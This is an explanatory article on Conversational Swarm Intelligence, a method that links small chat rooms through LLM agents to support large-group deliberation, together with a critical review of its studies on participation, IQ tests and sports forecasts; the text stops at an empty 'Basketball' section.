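# Conversational Swarm Intelligence: large-scale deliberation in small groups linked by AI agents

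## What is conversational swarm intelligence and how does it work?

Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) is a method that lets a group too large for a single conversation hold a live discussion online. Software splits the group into chat rooms of about five people and puts an AI agent in each. The agent runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. It picks out the arguments people make in its room and passes them to the agents in other rooms, which post them as ordinary chat messages. Meanwhile, a language model estimates from each person's messages which answer they favour and how strongly, and the system combines these estimates into an answer for the whole group.

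Louis Rosenberg and colleagues at Unanimous AI, an American company founded in 2014, introduced CSI in 2023. They run CSI, which they now also call Hyperchat AI, on the company's Thinkscape platform. It followed the company's Artificial Swarm Intelligence, a graphical method in which people jointly pull a pointer towards one of several fixed answers. The pointer showed which answer a group chose but not why, so the company developed CSI to try to capture the reasons as well.

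### The group-size problem

Conversation does not scale well to large groups. In *Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue*, Fay, Garrod and Carletta (2000) put 150 undergraduates into ten groups of five and ten groups of ten. Each student read a one-page case of plagiarism and ranked 13 issues by their importance to it. The groups then discussed the case around a table for about 20 minutes, after which each student ranked the issues again according to what the group had said and agreed. In groups of five, people's second rankings agreed most with those of the members they had traded turns with, even after correcting for prior agreement. In groups of ten, that effect disappeared, and people's rankings agreed most with those of whoever had talked most. Speakers in the small groups interrupted 31% of turns, compared with 25% in the large ones, and their turns averaged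 16.8 words, compared with 22.0. Fay and colleagues call the small-group pattern dialogue and the large-group pattern monologue.

CSI's developers draw on this and related research for their rule that a room should hold four to seven people. That range is a sensible starting guess for chat rooms, but the experiment supports it only indirectly. It measured whose view of the meeting people came away with, not whether groups of five decide better. It also involved spoken discussion, where one person talks at a time. In a text chat, ten people can type at once, and the constraint is reading.

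Polls have no such limit, because participants don't have to listen to one another. Averaging or counting people's independent answers to get a single answer is known as using the "wisdom of the crowd". In the standard example, described by Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023) in *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a Pilot Study*, Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a livestock fair and found that the median was closer than the vast majority of individual guesses. The method works because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. It works less well when people have influenced one another, because they then tend to err in the same direction. Polls also don't let people share their reasoning, so somebody who knows a decisive fact about the ox can't tell the others and still gets only one vote in 787.

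CSI tries to combine the exchange of arguments in a small discussion with the large number of participants in a poll. Schools of fish inspired its design. Each fish senses only its nearest neighbours, but information about a predator spreads through the whole school because these neighbourhoods overlap. People cannot follow two conversations at once, so CSI uses AI agents to pass information between groups. The analogy with fish is not evidence that the design works.

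### One session, step by step

In an early example of the procedure, Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann had 81 American voters discuss a political question by text for six minutes. Their paper, *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enables Rapid Group Insights* (2023), includes the scoring rules they used.

The voters watched a 90-second animation that explained how the system worked, including that each room would have an artificial agent as an extra member. The platform then divided them at random into 15 rooms of five or six voters, where they could write anything at any time.

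An agent read the chat in batches as it went on. The language model extracted any new proposals from each batch, along with the reasons people gave for and against existing ones, and estimated the conviction behind each remark. The system stored all of this in a database, which it could later use to write up the group's case for and against each option.

The next step was the relay, which distinguishes CSI from a set of separate focus groups. At intervals, a surrogate agent (the company's name for an agent that speaks for people in another room) expressed one room's points in the next room as first-person chat. If people in one room liked a candidate because voters already knew his name, the agent in the next room might say that it favoured him for his name recognition. The people there could agree, object or carry on as before, and any replies could be relayed in turn. In the 2023 design,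 each room had one agent to listen and another to speak; later versions use one agent for both.

Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024) state in *Towards Collective Superintelligence* that surrogate agents are designed to pass on only what people in other rooms have said, and a later version also adjusts an agent's wording to convey how strongly those people felt. This prevents agents from adding invented opinions if the language model works as intended. The agents are still not neutral, because the model determines what the next room hears, and how forcefully, when it chooses one point from a room's chat and rephrases it.

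Finally, the system determines the group's answer from the conversation, without a vote. After every 5 messages in a room, or at most 15 seconds after a new one, it used a language model (GPT-3.5 in this session) to give each person in that room a conviction score for each option, from -3 for extreme opposition to +3 for extreme support. Anyone who had not mentioned an option, or had expressed no preference about it, scored 0 on it. The system averaged each option's scores over all the participants, and the option with the highest average at the end of the six minutes became the group's answer.

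These rules can favor an option with a few strong supporters over one with many mild supporters. Suppose that in a group of five, two people argue passionately for option X (+3 each) and the other three never mention it, while all five say option Y would be acceptable (+1 each). X wins because it averages 6/5 = 1.2 and Y averages 5/5 = 1.0. If people had voted for every option they approved of, Y would have won by five votes to two. The extra weight for conviction is useful if the two enthusiasts know something relevant, but it adds noise if they are just emphatic people. Because silence scores zero, the rules also treat people who are undecided the same as people who type too slowly to give their view.

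Much therefore depends on how accurately the model interprets participants' messages. Rosenberg and colleagues checked the preference labels by hand and judged them highly accurate. The model could misinterpret sarcasm, hedging, or an "agreed" that arrives three messages after the comment it answers, and participants have no ballot to correct such errors.

### How the design changed

In the 2023 version, each agent sent its points to a neighbouring room, so an argument could reach a distant room only if people in the rooms in between took it up. In the system that Rosenberg and colleagues used in 2024, an agent could send a point to any other room, and a matchmaking program chose the room based on the state of the conversation in each.

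*Large-Scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation Using Swarm Intelligence and Generative AI* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a more targeted matchmaker. It tracks which rooms have a new idea to send and which have gone long enough without receiving one, then picks the available idea that seems most likely to challenge the receiving room. *Hyperchat and Hypervideo* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2025) calls this component the "Conversational Matching Engine" and explains that challenges are useful because people who simply agree with one another reveal little about how sure they are, whereas an objection makes them defend their view or give it up.

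Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues describe the 2026 version's "Deliberative Matching Engine" in *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups*. The engine records which arguments the people in each room have already heard, from either a participant or an agent, and sends them the new argument that most challenges their prevailing opinion. If people in a room expect the Minnesota Timberwolves to beat the Portland Trail Blazers by more than the bookmakers' margin, their agent will probably give reasons to doubt this. The system already sent each room challenging arguments in 2025, before the engine had this name.

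This works very differently from a school of fish. Suppose four rooms out of five lean towards the same team. The agents in those rooms will mostly argue against it, and only the agent in the fifth room will argue for it. The minority's arguments therefore get much more airtime than its size would warrant, which is a reasonable precaution against the group talking itself into an early favourite. But it also makes the arguments a room hears a poor guide to what the other rooms think.

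The 2026 version supplies that guide separately, as a live graph of support for each option. The graph first covers only a participant's own room, then one or two other rooms as well, and finally everybody, with a dotted line marking the group's average position. Participants can then say why they find the forecast too high or too low. In 2023, when Rosenberg and colleagues had 241 people estimate the number of gumballs in a jar, the company's system computed a weighted average of the group's views but did not show it to them.

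The graph may bring back the social influence that small rooms were meant to limit. The argument for small rooms was that a loud or early speaker can sway only four or five people, and that a point has to win support again in every room it enters. A graph of the whole group's opinion reaches everyone at once. Someone who sees 70% of the support on one side may move there for that reason alone, and the group then starts to lose the independent errors that make averaging work. Rosenberg and colleagues answer that the graph's gradual widening prevents this, because people see little beyond their own room while they are still forming a view. This is a decent answer to the worry about early bandwagons, but a weaker one for late bandwagons, because the final forecast depends on where people stand when time runs out, and by then the graph covers the full group. Their study of basketball forecasts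 had no comparison group without the graph, so the question is still open.

The 2025 design also allows for a contributor agent, which brings in facts from outside the discussion. The company keeps it separate from the surrogate agent so that people can tell which points came from other participants and which from a machine. The newest contributor agents search the web and share what they find without being asked. Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, tested them in rooms of four or five, where the agents wrote 18% of the messages. In June 2026 the company also had AI agents join people in debating who would win the football World Cup, according to Unanimous AI's *We've Been Busy* (2026).

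So the published studies tested different versions of the system, with changes to both the relays and the way of choosing an answer. For example, in *Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in a Real-world Forecasting Task*, a 2025 study of baseball forecasts by Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues, the groups also had to settle on a winning margin. The table compares the main versions.

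| Study | People and rooms | Where relays went | How the system chose an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023 (voters) | 81 in 15 rooms | A neighbouring room | Highest average score from -3 to +3 |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023 (gumballs) | 241 in 47 rooms | A neighbouring room | Average of ten possible numbers, weighted by support |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024 (IQ test) | About 35 in 7 rooms | Any room, through matchmaking | Option with the strongest support |
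| Schumann and colleagues, 2025 (baseball) | 20 to 25 in 5 rooms | Other rooms, with preference for unheard challenges | Weighted average of predicted winning margins |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026 (basketball) | 25 to 30 in 5 or 6 rooms | Any room, unheard challenges only | Weighted average from -2 to +2, with a band for toss-ups |

A good result from 2023 is evidence about a system that used relays between neighbouring rooms and a hidden average. It gives some support to the general idea of linking small rooms, but less to the matching engine and live graph that customers get today.

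### From support to a forecast

The 2026 scoring rule differs from the 2023 one. In the basketball study, each group had to choose which of two teams would "beat the spread", meaning do better than the margin set by bookmakers, and whether to stake 10 or 20 imaginary points on that team, which gave four options. The two stakes were meant to separate confident forecasts from hesitant ones and to give people something to discuss when they all liked the same team.

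For each person the language model divides 100% of support among the four options. It goes by what the person has written, including how they responded to counterarguments. The system then combines these figures across the whole group and gives each option a value: -2 for Team A at high stakes, -1 for A at low stakes, +1 for B at low stakes and +2 for B at high stakes. With *w* for the share of support behind an option, the group's score is

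score = (-2 × *w*[A, high]) + (-1 × *w*[A, low]) + (1 × *w*[B, low]) + (2 × *w*[B, high]).

Say the shares are 10% for A at high stakes, 30% for A at low stakes, 35% for B at low stakes and 25% for B at high stakes. The score is then -0.20 - 0.30 + 0.35 + 0.50 = +0.35, and the group picks B. Scores between -0.08 and +0.08 count as a toss-up and yield no forecast, which happened in 6 of the study's 56 games.

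Here too, a strongly held minority view can win. If 40% of the support is for A at high stakes and 60% is for B at low stakes, the score is -0.80 + 0.60 = -0.20, so the group picks A. This may well suit a forecasting tool, on the theory that confident people have better grounds, but it would be harder to defend in a tool for finding out what the majority prefers.

### Scale and use in late 2026

The company claims its method can work with far more people than its experiments have included. In 2023 Rosenberg and colleagues wrote that 400, 4,000 or even 40,000 people could deliberate together in this way, and in its 2026 announcements the company still refers to teams of "potentially unlimited size". Thinkscape takes up to 250 people, although the stated limit in May 2025 was 400 for text and voice-to-text. The largest published experiment is the gumball study, with 241 participants.

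This gap matters because a room can receive only a limited number of ideas in a session. In the 2025 brainstorming study, about 75 people worked in 15 rooms for 12 minutes at a time, and the agents passed ideas along every 30 to 60 seconds. Each room would therefore receive about 12 to 24 relays per session, roughly enough to get an idea from each of the 14 others. With 40,000 people in rooms of five, there would be 8,000 rooms, and each could receive ideas directly from perhaps two or three in every thousand. The outcome would then depend almost entirely on which arguments the software selected to spread. The company plans to handle this scale with a hierarchy, in which groups of rooms sit inside larger groups and a matching engine runs at every level. Rosenberg and colleagues describe this structure in some detail, but none of the validation studies they list used it.

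Almost all the evidence about CSI comes from people with a commercial interest in it. Rosenberg is chief executive and chief scientist of Unanimous AI, which sells access to Thinkscape, and most of his co-authors work for the company. Several of the studies also have co-authors at Carnegie Mellon University. In July 2026 Unanimous AI (2026) announced its 40th patent, for a video version of the method. The company says Fortune 500 corporations, the US Department of Energy and the United Nations have used its platforms, which include an older graphical product as well as Thinkscape.

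The US Air Force is also a customer. In May 2026 Unanimous AI (2026) announced a one-year contract with AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation arm, to build the method into Microsoft Teams, so that large, scattered staffs could use it in software they already have. The contract shows that a large organisation finds the idea promising, but it is not an independent trial of the method.

In August 2026 the company added translation. Unanimous AI (2026) reported a live demonstration in which 114 people in 21 countries held one discussion in seven languages, with each person reading and writing only in their own. Translation is a natural extension of the system because the agents already restate every argument before passing it on, and can just as easily restate it in another language. Asked which professions are best for today's college students, the participants proposed more than 100 careers and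 settled on the skilled trades. The announcement does not include any measure of how accurately the arguments were translated.

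## Do linked groups talk more evenly and solve problems better?

The first CSI experiments measured how much people wrote and how evenly they shared the writing. Later ones measured whether groups got the right answer. CSI groups did well on both kinds of measure, but every comparison was with something that differed from CSI in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from linking the rooms.

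### Participation

In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence, a Pilot Study* (2023), Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues had about 25 student volunteers discuss ten questions, five in a single chat room and five in linked rooms of about five people. They counted each person's suggestions, explanations, agreements, disagreements and questions. The average was 7.28 in the single room and 9.48 in the linked rooms, an increase of 30%. The variance, a measure of how widely people's totals differed, fell by 7.2%, from 94.6 to 87.8. This understates how much more even participation became, because the spread usually grows when everyone writes more. Relative to the average, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) fell by about a quarter.

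The 30% increase had a p-value below 0.05, meaning that if the two formats had the same effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large less than 5% of the time. The p-value is not the probability that the finding is wrong, and it doesn't identify what caused the difference. Eight of the ten questions were chess puzzles, which would have made accuracy easy to compare, but the paper reports only how much people contributed.

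In a larger test, reported in *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enhances Groupwise Deliberation* (2023), Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues recruited two groups of 48 paid participants. Each group spent six minutes discussing which jobs AI most threatens and another six on the biggest risk from AI. One group started in a single chat room and switched to CSI, and the other did the reverse. With CSI, people sent 46% more messages and typed 51% more characters than in the single chat room (p < 0.001 for both). The quietest people increased their output most. Some of that increase would probably have happened anyway, because people who are unusually quiet in one session tend to be closer to average in another.

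To measure how much a few people dominated, the researchers divided the output of a participant at the 90th percentile of activity by that of one at the 10th. The abstract reports a 37% smaller gap with CSI. But in the results section, the single room's ratio is 37% higher than CSI's, which would make CSI's ratio only 27% lower. Both figures are for characters typed. By number of messages, the single room's ratio was 13% higher.

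A single chat room of 48 people is also a weak baseline. At 0.70 messages per person per minute, the room produced about 34 messages a minute, or one every 1.8 seconds, which is too fast to read or answer. A CSI room of five produced about five messages a minute. Splitting the 48 people into separate rooms without AI would also have slowed the chat to a readable pace. The two experiments are decent evidence that people take part more in small rooms than in one huge room, but they don't show that the rooms need to be linked.

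Most participants surveyed also said they preferred CSI. Rosenberg and colleagues surveyed only the second group of 48, in which 65% preferred CSI and 16% preferred the single room. In the 2025 brainstorming study, two groups of about 75 people thought up new uses for a company's surplus traffic cones and toilet plungers. Each group used CSI for one object and a single chat room for the other, in opposite orders. Of the 147 people who completed the survey, 75% preferred CSI overall. Between 66% and 88% favoured it on each of seven questions, including which method made them feel more heard and which brought out better answers.

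Rosenberg and colleagues did not score the ideas, although they adapted the exercise from a standard test of creativity. The participants' opinions are a poor substitute, because each person saw the discussion in only one of 15 rooms, plus whatever the agents relayed, and could hardly judge the whole group's output. The survey is better evidence that people enjoyed the session and felt some ownership of the result, which is useful to an organisation that wants its staff to accept a decision.

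### The gumball test

Rosenberg and colleagues tested the accuracy of a CSI group by asking 241 people to estimate the number of gumballs in a photograph of a jar. Participants chose among ten possible numbers, once alone in a survey and once in 47 linked rooms, with up to four minutes each time. The researchers also asked GPT-4 for an estimate. The reported errors imply that the jar held about 660 gumballs.

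| Method | Error in gumballs | Error in percent |
|---|---|---|
| CSI | 82 | 12% |
| Average of the survey answers | 163 | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 279 | 42% |
| Average individual | 361 | 55% |

CSI's estimate had half the error of the survey average, but the study used only one jar. A CSI session produces a single final number however many people take part, so the study compares one CSI estimate with one survey average. With another jar, the survey average might have been closer. To show that CSI generally beats averaging, researchers would need to test it on many different quantities, preferably with many groups.

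The p-value below 0.001 doesn't fill this gap. The results section reports a test only against the average individual, though the abstract's wording could suggest that the p-value also applies to the survey average. The average individual is easy to beat, because the error of an average can never be larger than the average error, as Mercier and Claidière (2021) point out in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* If two people guess 500 and 900 when the answer is 660, they are off by 160 and 240, or 200 on average. Their average guess is 700, which is off by only 40.

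The GPT-4 figure comes from a single attempt in 2023, in which the model estimated the jar's dimensions and calculated its answer from them. We can't use its error to judge how a CSI group would compare with a current model.

### The IQ test

The 2024 IQ study is stronger evidence because it used many questions. Rosenberg and colleagues gave groups of about 35 paid participants Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test in which people choose which of eight images completes a visual pattern. The groups had up to four minutes per question and averaged 80.5% correct. Another 35 people recruited through the same provider took the test alone and averaged 45.7%, with a standard deviation of 18.6 percentage points. None of them scored as high as the average CSI group. On the harder half of the questions, the CSI groups got 70.1% right and the individuals 29.5%.

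The researchers converted the groups' score into an IQ with the usual formula, in which each standard deviation above the average is worth 15 points:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (80.5 - 45.7) / 18.6 = 128.

This formula sets 100 at the average of the study's 35 individual test-takers, whereas a normal IQ test sets it at the average of a large sample chosen to represent the population. If people who take online tests for a small fee are better or worse at these puzzles than the general public, or try less hard, a score based on a representative sample could differ a lot from 128. The claim that the groups reached the 97th percentile has the same weakness.

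The paper also doesn't state how many groups took the test. It compares the scores of groups and individuals question by question and reports a p-value below 0.001 for the difference. This shows that the advantage was consistent across questions, but not how much the result would vary from one group to another.

Voting alone could account for more than half of the gain. Rosenberg and colleagues drew individual tests at random, sorted them into six simulated rooms of five or six people, and took the most popular answer in each room and then the most popular answer among the rooms. Over 10,000 repetitions, this simulated vote averaged 64.1% correct, or "IQ 115" on the same scale. That is 18.4 percentage points above the individuals, while the CSI groups were 34.8 points above them. A single count of everyone's votes might have done better, because voting in stages ignores the size of each room's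 majority. The remaining 16.4 points come from everything the simulated groups lacked, including discussion and conviction scores as well as relays.

Rosenberg and colleagues also compare their result with a 2019 study of Artificial Swarm Intelligence, the company's earlier pointer method. Groups using the pointer gained 14 IQ points on a Raven's test, half of CSI's 28. People may solve puzzles better when they can explain their reasoning than when they can only pull a pointer. But the company ran the two studies years apart with different participants, so the comparison is rough at best.

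### Do the relays add anything?

Small-group discussion is an old idea, so any novelty in CSI must come from the links between rooms. To test those links, researchers would need to run the same kind of rooms on the same questions, turn off the relays for half of the groups, and combine everyone's answers in the same way. Neither a single large chat room nor the simulated vote can isolate the effect of the relays, because the large room also removes the small rooms and the vote removes the discussion.

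*Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, 2025) reviews the company's validation studies and lists none with this control. A limited search of research preprints found neither such an experiment nor an independent replication of a CSI result. The gap is strange, since the company could presumably run the test by turning off one feature of its platform.

There is good reason to expect unlinked rooms to do well on an IQ test. People can demonstrate the answers to one another, so a single solver can often persuade a whole room. Mercier and Claidière tested people on a puzzle of this kind. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though most people say it's impossible to tell. If Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried John, and if she isn't, married Paul is looking at her.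 The share of correct answers rose from 12% to 84% once people could talk.

By a rough calculation, separate small rooms could plausibly score about as well as the CSI groups without any relays. On the harder half of the Raven's questions, individuals were right 29.5% of the time. If five such people work independently, the chance that at least one of them is right is 1 - 0.705^5, or about 83%. If that person always persuaded the others, separate rooms of five would score about 83%, compared with 70.1% for the CSI groups. The real figure would be lower, because some questions are much harder than others, some correct answers are lucky guesses, and some solvers are bad at explaining.

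Separate groups also do well at estimating quantities. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked 5,180 people at a live event questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then formed groups of five that had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four questions. The average of four groups' answers had 49.2% less error than the average of 1,400 individual guesses. The groups used no AI and did not exchange information with each other. On questions people hadn't discussed, their second guesses reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%, so the improvement did not come simply from thinking again.

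The gumball group's estimate had about 50% less error than its survey average, which is about the same improvement that Navajas and colleagues got from unlinked groups. The tasks differed, and the match may be a coincidence. But the gumball rooms were barely linked, since their agents relayed messages only to neighbouring rooms. If the agents relayed messages about once a minute, as in the studies with 25 and 48 people, an argument could have reached only about four of the other 46 rooms before time ran out.

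Relaying arguments between groups could even do harm. In the experiment by Navajas and colleagues, discussion brought the guesses within each group closer together but moved the groups further apart. Averaging the revised guesses of people from different groups gave 26% less error, on average, than averaging those of the same number of people from whole groups of five. That advantage depends on separate groups making different mistakes, and it would be lost if agents carried one persuasive but mistaken argument into every group.

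The best argument for relays is that they can spread knowledge that few people have. Suppose only 5% of people can solve a problem. A room of five then has a 23% chance of containing a solver, so in a group of 35, typically only one or two of the seven rooms would get the answer, and the others would outvote them. Yet there is an 83% chance that at least one of the 35 people can solve it. If the agents carry that person's reasoning to every room, all seven could get it right. In the IQ study, CSI's advantage over individuals was larger on hard questions, which fits this account, although ordinary discussion could produce the same pattern.

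Answers can spread through overlapping conversations. Mercier and Claidière tested this with 1,958 visitors to science events in 11 French towns, in groups of roughly 20 to 200. People sat in a grid and talked with up to eight neighbours, so every conversation overlapped with others. Thirteen groups worked on logical or mathematical puzzles. Before the discussion, most people had the right answer in only two of these groups; afterwards, most had it in all 13. This is close to the fish-school arrangement that CSI imitates, but here people passed on the arguments themselves and could question their neighbours face to face, whereas CSI relies on text messages from agents, which may be less convincing.

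The IQ paper records the same process in CSI. For one question, Rosenberg and colleagues charted support for the correct answer, H, in eight rooms (the paper's description of the method has seven). The chart separates messages that first brought an argument for H into a room from messages that reinforced H after someone there had argued for it. Over four minutes, H became the answer with the most support. On another question, a wrong answer led at first, and the correct one took a lasting lead after 106 seconds. These examples show that the mechanism can work, but not that the rooms would have failed without it. Two examples are also too few to tell how often the agents spread a wrong answer.

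### Could an AI agent help without linking the rooms?

When an AI agent relays an argument from another group, it often disagrees with the people in the room. Having an agent speak up like this might help a group wherever the argument came from. Two experiments by researchers outside Unanimous AI tested AI facilitators in single, unlinked groups. Both used a "hidden profile" task, in which each person has some facts the others lack, and the group can identify the best option only by pooling them.

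In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. A third of the groups had no facilitator, a third had an AI facilitator that wrote to the whole group, and a third had a private AI facilitator for each member. The facilitators summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against an early consensus, but they didn't know the candidates' ratings or which candidate was best. With either kind of facilitator, 56.5% of groups agreed on the best candidate, compared with 32.6% without one (p = 0.022 for each comparison).

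That is a large improvement, though it may partly reflect more agreement rather than better judgement. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and members of facilitated groups were much more likely to all agree on a candidate, whether or not it was the right one. Shared facilitators got people to reveal more of their private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7. Private facilitators did not significantly increase this number, yet their groups were right just as often.

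Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, found no such improvement. They asked 281 groups of five to choose a city to host a sporting event. Each group had either no help, a written reminder to share information, a human facilitator or an AI facilitator. Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 possible facts than unaided groups did. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the AI-facilitated groups, compared with 39% of the unaided ones. But 23% of the AI-facilitated groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of the unaided groups, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

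The groups mainly struggled to use the facts they had shared. If the AI-facilitated groups had added up the advantages and disadvantages they mentioned, 63% of them would have chosen the best city. The task was also harder than the hiring task in one respect, because each person's own facts favoured the same wrong city, whereas in the hiring task each person's facts pointed to a different candidate. Alsobay and colleagues also used an older model, GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds, while Córdova and colleagues used GPT-5, which posted only when it judged that a message would help.

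In the city experiment, groups shared more information and involved more of their members but did not choose any better, which is a reason not to treat CSI's participation results as evidence of better decisions. The hiring experiment suggests that an agent can improve a group's answer without bringing in anything from outside the group. A thorough test of CSI would therefore compare rooms with relays, rooms with silent agents, and rooms with agents that summarise and challenge people using only what their own room has discussed. It would show that the links between rooms help only if the first kind of room did better than the third.

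## Does it forecast better than crowds, bookmakers and markets?

Sports forecasts are a good test of a group's judgement because they can be checked against the final score. Two CSI studies compared groups with their typical member, and in both the groups forecast better. Two studies used bookmakers' odds, but neither shows that CSI had a clear advantage over the odds across all the games. Only one forecasting study compares CSI with a simple vote of the same people.

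### The pointer method and its record

Unanimous AI ran forecasting studies with Artificial Swarm Intelligence (ASI) long before CSI. Participants see a puck and a few possible answers on the screen. Each person drags a small magnet with the mouse, and the puck moves according to the combined pull. A magnet pulls hardest close to the puck's rim, so people have to keep following the puck to keep their influence. The software also infers conviction from people's movements and weights them differently depending on whether they hold firm, adapt or waver. The puck usually settles on an answer within 10 to 60 seconds.

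Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues (2019), in *"Human Swarming" Amplifies Accuracy and ROI when Forecasting Financial Markets*, tested the method on groups of 7 to 36 active traders. Every Tuesday for 19 weeks, the traders predicted whether the S&P 500 share index, gold, gold-mining shares and crude oil would be higher or lower by Friday. Individuals were right 56.6% of the time, their most popular answer 66.2% and the pointer 77.0% (p = 0.022 for the pointer against the most popular answer). This is a strong result because the pointer beat a vote of the same people. However, the traders always answered the survey before using the pointer. Gold and gold-mining shares also tend to move together, so the 76 forecasts carry less information than 76 independent ones.

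The gain was smaller for doctors. In *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* (2019), Patel, Rosenberg and colleagues asked two groups, 13 radiologists in all, to judge whether 50 chest X-rays showed pneumonia. Individuals averaged 76% correct, a majority vote 80% and the pointer 84%. With the pointer, one group judged two more X-rays correctly than by vote, and the other group three more.

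The company's later summaries overstate both results. *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) describes the traders' improvement as 36% over combined survey answers and the radiologists' as 33% fewer errors than "traditional methods". Both figures actually compare the groups with individuals. Compared with a vote, the traders' accuracy rose by 16% and the radiologists' errors fell by 20%.

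*Artificial Swarm Intelligence vs Vegas Betting Markets* (Rosenberg and Willcox, 2018) compared ASI with bookmakers. Betting odds imply a probability of winning. For example, a $130 bet that wins $100 breaks even if the team wins 130 / 230 = 57% of the time. Groups of 25 to 36 fans predicted 200 ice hockey games and got 61% right, compared with the 55% implied by the odds (p = 0.0665).

The 85% win rate in the abstract covers only 20 "picks of the week", of which 17 won, although the abstract mentions only the 200 games. The odds implied a 62% win rate for these picks. The groups named them before the games, so they fairly test whether a group knows which of its forecasts to trust. But the published p-value of 0.0057 overstates the evidence. If each pick had a 62% chance of winning, the chance of 17 or more wins out of 20 would be about 0.024. The published figure is close to the chance of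 18 or more.

People using the pointer also can't propose an answer that isn't on the screen or tell the others their reason for pulling hard toward one, such as an injury to a player.

### The Kentucky Derby and the World Cup

In 2016 an ASI group predicted the first four finishers in the Kentucky Derby in exact order, a bet that paid 540 to 1. The racetrack then made Unanimous AI an official partner for 2017, and the company published new picks, this time from a group of racing experts. *Artificial Intelligence Fails on Kentucky Derby Predictions* (Morris, 2017) reported that the group's top three horses finished fourth, eighth and tenth, and its fourth choice won. The company commented that some outcomes are "just not predictable".

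We can't learn much about the method from either race. The company was running prediction sessions every week, and people hear about the successful predictions rather than the failures. A forecaster who makes 100 predictions at 540 to 1 has about a 17% chance of getting at least one right by luck.

The 2026 World Cup forecast did better but has the same problem. On 12 June, a day after the tournament opened, Unanimous AI (2026) announced that 44 fans and 11 AI agents had debated on Thinkscape for 40 minutes and picked Spain to win, with France, Argentina and England completing the top four. Spain beat Argentina 1-0 in the final, according to DW's *Spain wins second World Cup after beating Argentina in final* (2026), and Chronicle.lu reported that England beat France 6-4 for third place. The group had correctly picked the winner and all four semi-finalists.

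Many others had also picked Spain. Researchers at LMU Munich found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did, and Digital Today reported that four of seven AI models did. All seven put Spain, Argentina and France in their top tier, so three of the four semi-finalists were standard choices. *Who Will Win FIFA World Cup 2026?* (Paul, 2026) describes four chatbots that also named Spain but gave it only a 16-17% chance. If that was roughly accurate, anyone who named the favourite had about a one-in-six chance of picking the winner. And because AI agents argued alongside the fans, we can't tell from the result how well the fans would have done without them.

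### Fantasy football

The first CSI forecasting study used a task too complicated to answer with a pointer. In fantasy football, contestants choose real players within a budget and score points based on how those players perform in that week's games. For 11 weeks, Rosenberg and colleagues had groups of 25 to 30 fans fill five positions, choosing from five candidates for each, with $32,500 of pretend money. Choosing a star quarterback leaves less money for the other positions, so the group has to plan ahead. Each person first chose a team alone in a survey. The group then discussed each position for four minutes on Thinkscape.

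The CSI teams averaged 86.8 points, compared with 77.2 for the median individual (p = 0.020) and 74.2 for a team of the most popular survey picks (p < 0.001). CSI and the popular picks scored the same on 40 of the 55 player choices, and CSI scored higher on 13 of the other 15.

The popular picks were a weak comparison, which makes the lopsided score less impressive. They did worse than the median individual, whereas a vote beat the average individual among both the traders and the radiologists. The reason is probably the budget. Some people will have saved on the running back to afford a better quarterback, and others the reverse, so voting on one position at a time can combine parts of both plans into a team that nobody would have chosen. In two of the weeks, the popular team went over budget and the researchers had to replace players. A fairer comparison would have been a complete team,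 such as the individual entry that shared the most players with everybody else's.

The survey also came first every week, so everyone had already worked through the same choices before the discussion gave them another 20 minutes to think. Rethinking alone may not help much, since it barely improved the crowd's estimates in the experiment by Navajas and colleagues. But a second attempt may help more with a budget puzzle than with guessing the height of the Eiffel Tower. Reversing the order in half of the weeks would have shown how much it mattered.

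### Baseball

The preprint *Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in an Authentic Forecasting Task* (Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares CSI with bookmakers. Groups of 20 to 25 fans spent five minutes on each of 59 baseball games, predicting the winner and the margin. The researchers classed a group's combined forecast as high confidence if it predicted a win by at least 1.5 runs. Of the 27 high-confidence picks, 78% were right, compared with the 57% implied by the bookmakers' odds (p = 0.020).

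The CSI groups got only 13 of the other 32 picks right, or 41%, when the odds implied 53%. Together with the 21 they got right out of the 27, that makes 34 of 59, or 58%. The odds implied about 32, or 55%. A forecaster with no advantage over the odds would do at least as well as the groups more than a third of the time.

A forecaster who is right 78% of the time when confident could still be very useful, even if the other forecasts are poor, because clients can ignore those. But the researchers needed to define "confident" before seeing the results. Otherwise they could have tried margins of one, 1.5 and two runs and reported whichever looked best. The 1.5-run rule appears in the paper's description of the method and matches a standard margin in baseball betting, so it wasn't arbitrary. However, the paper doesn't mention preregistration (filing a dated plan before the data came in), so readers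 can't confirm that the researchers chose the rule before seeing the results.

The low-confidence picks were right 41% of the time, when the odds implied 53%, and Schumann and colleagues calculate that betting against them would have returned 23%. Bad luck is a simpler explanation than the bias towards favourites that they suggest, since a shortfall of this size would happen by chance about one time in nine. Fans who back favourites out of habit should still be right about as often as the odds imply.

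### Basketball

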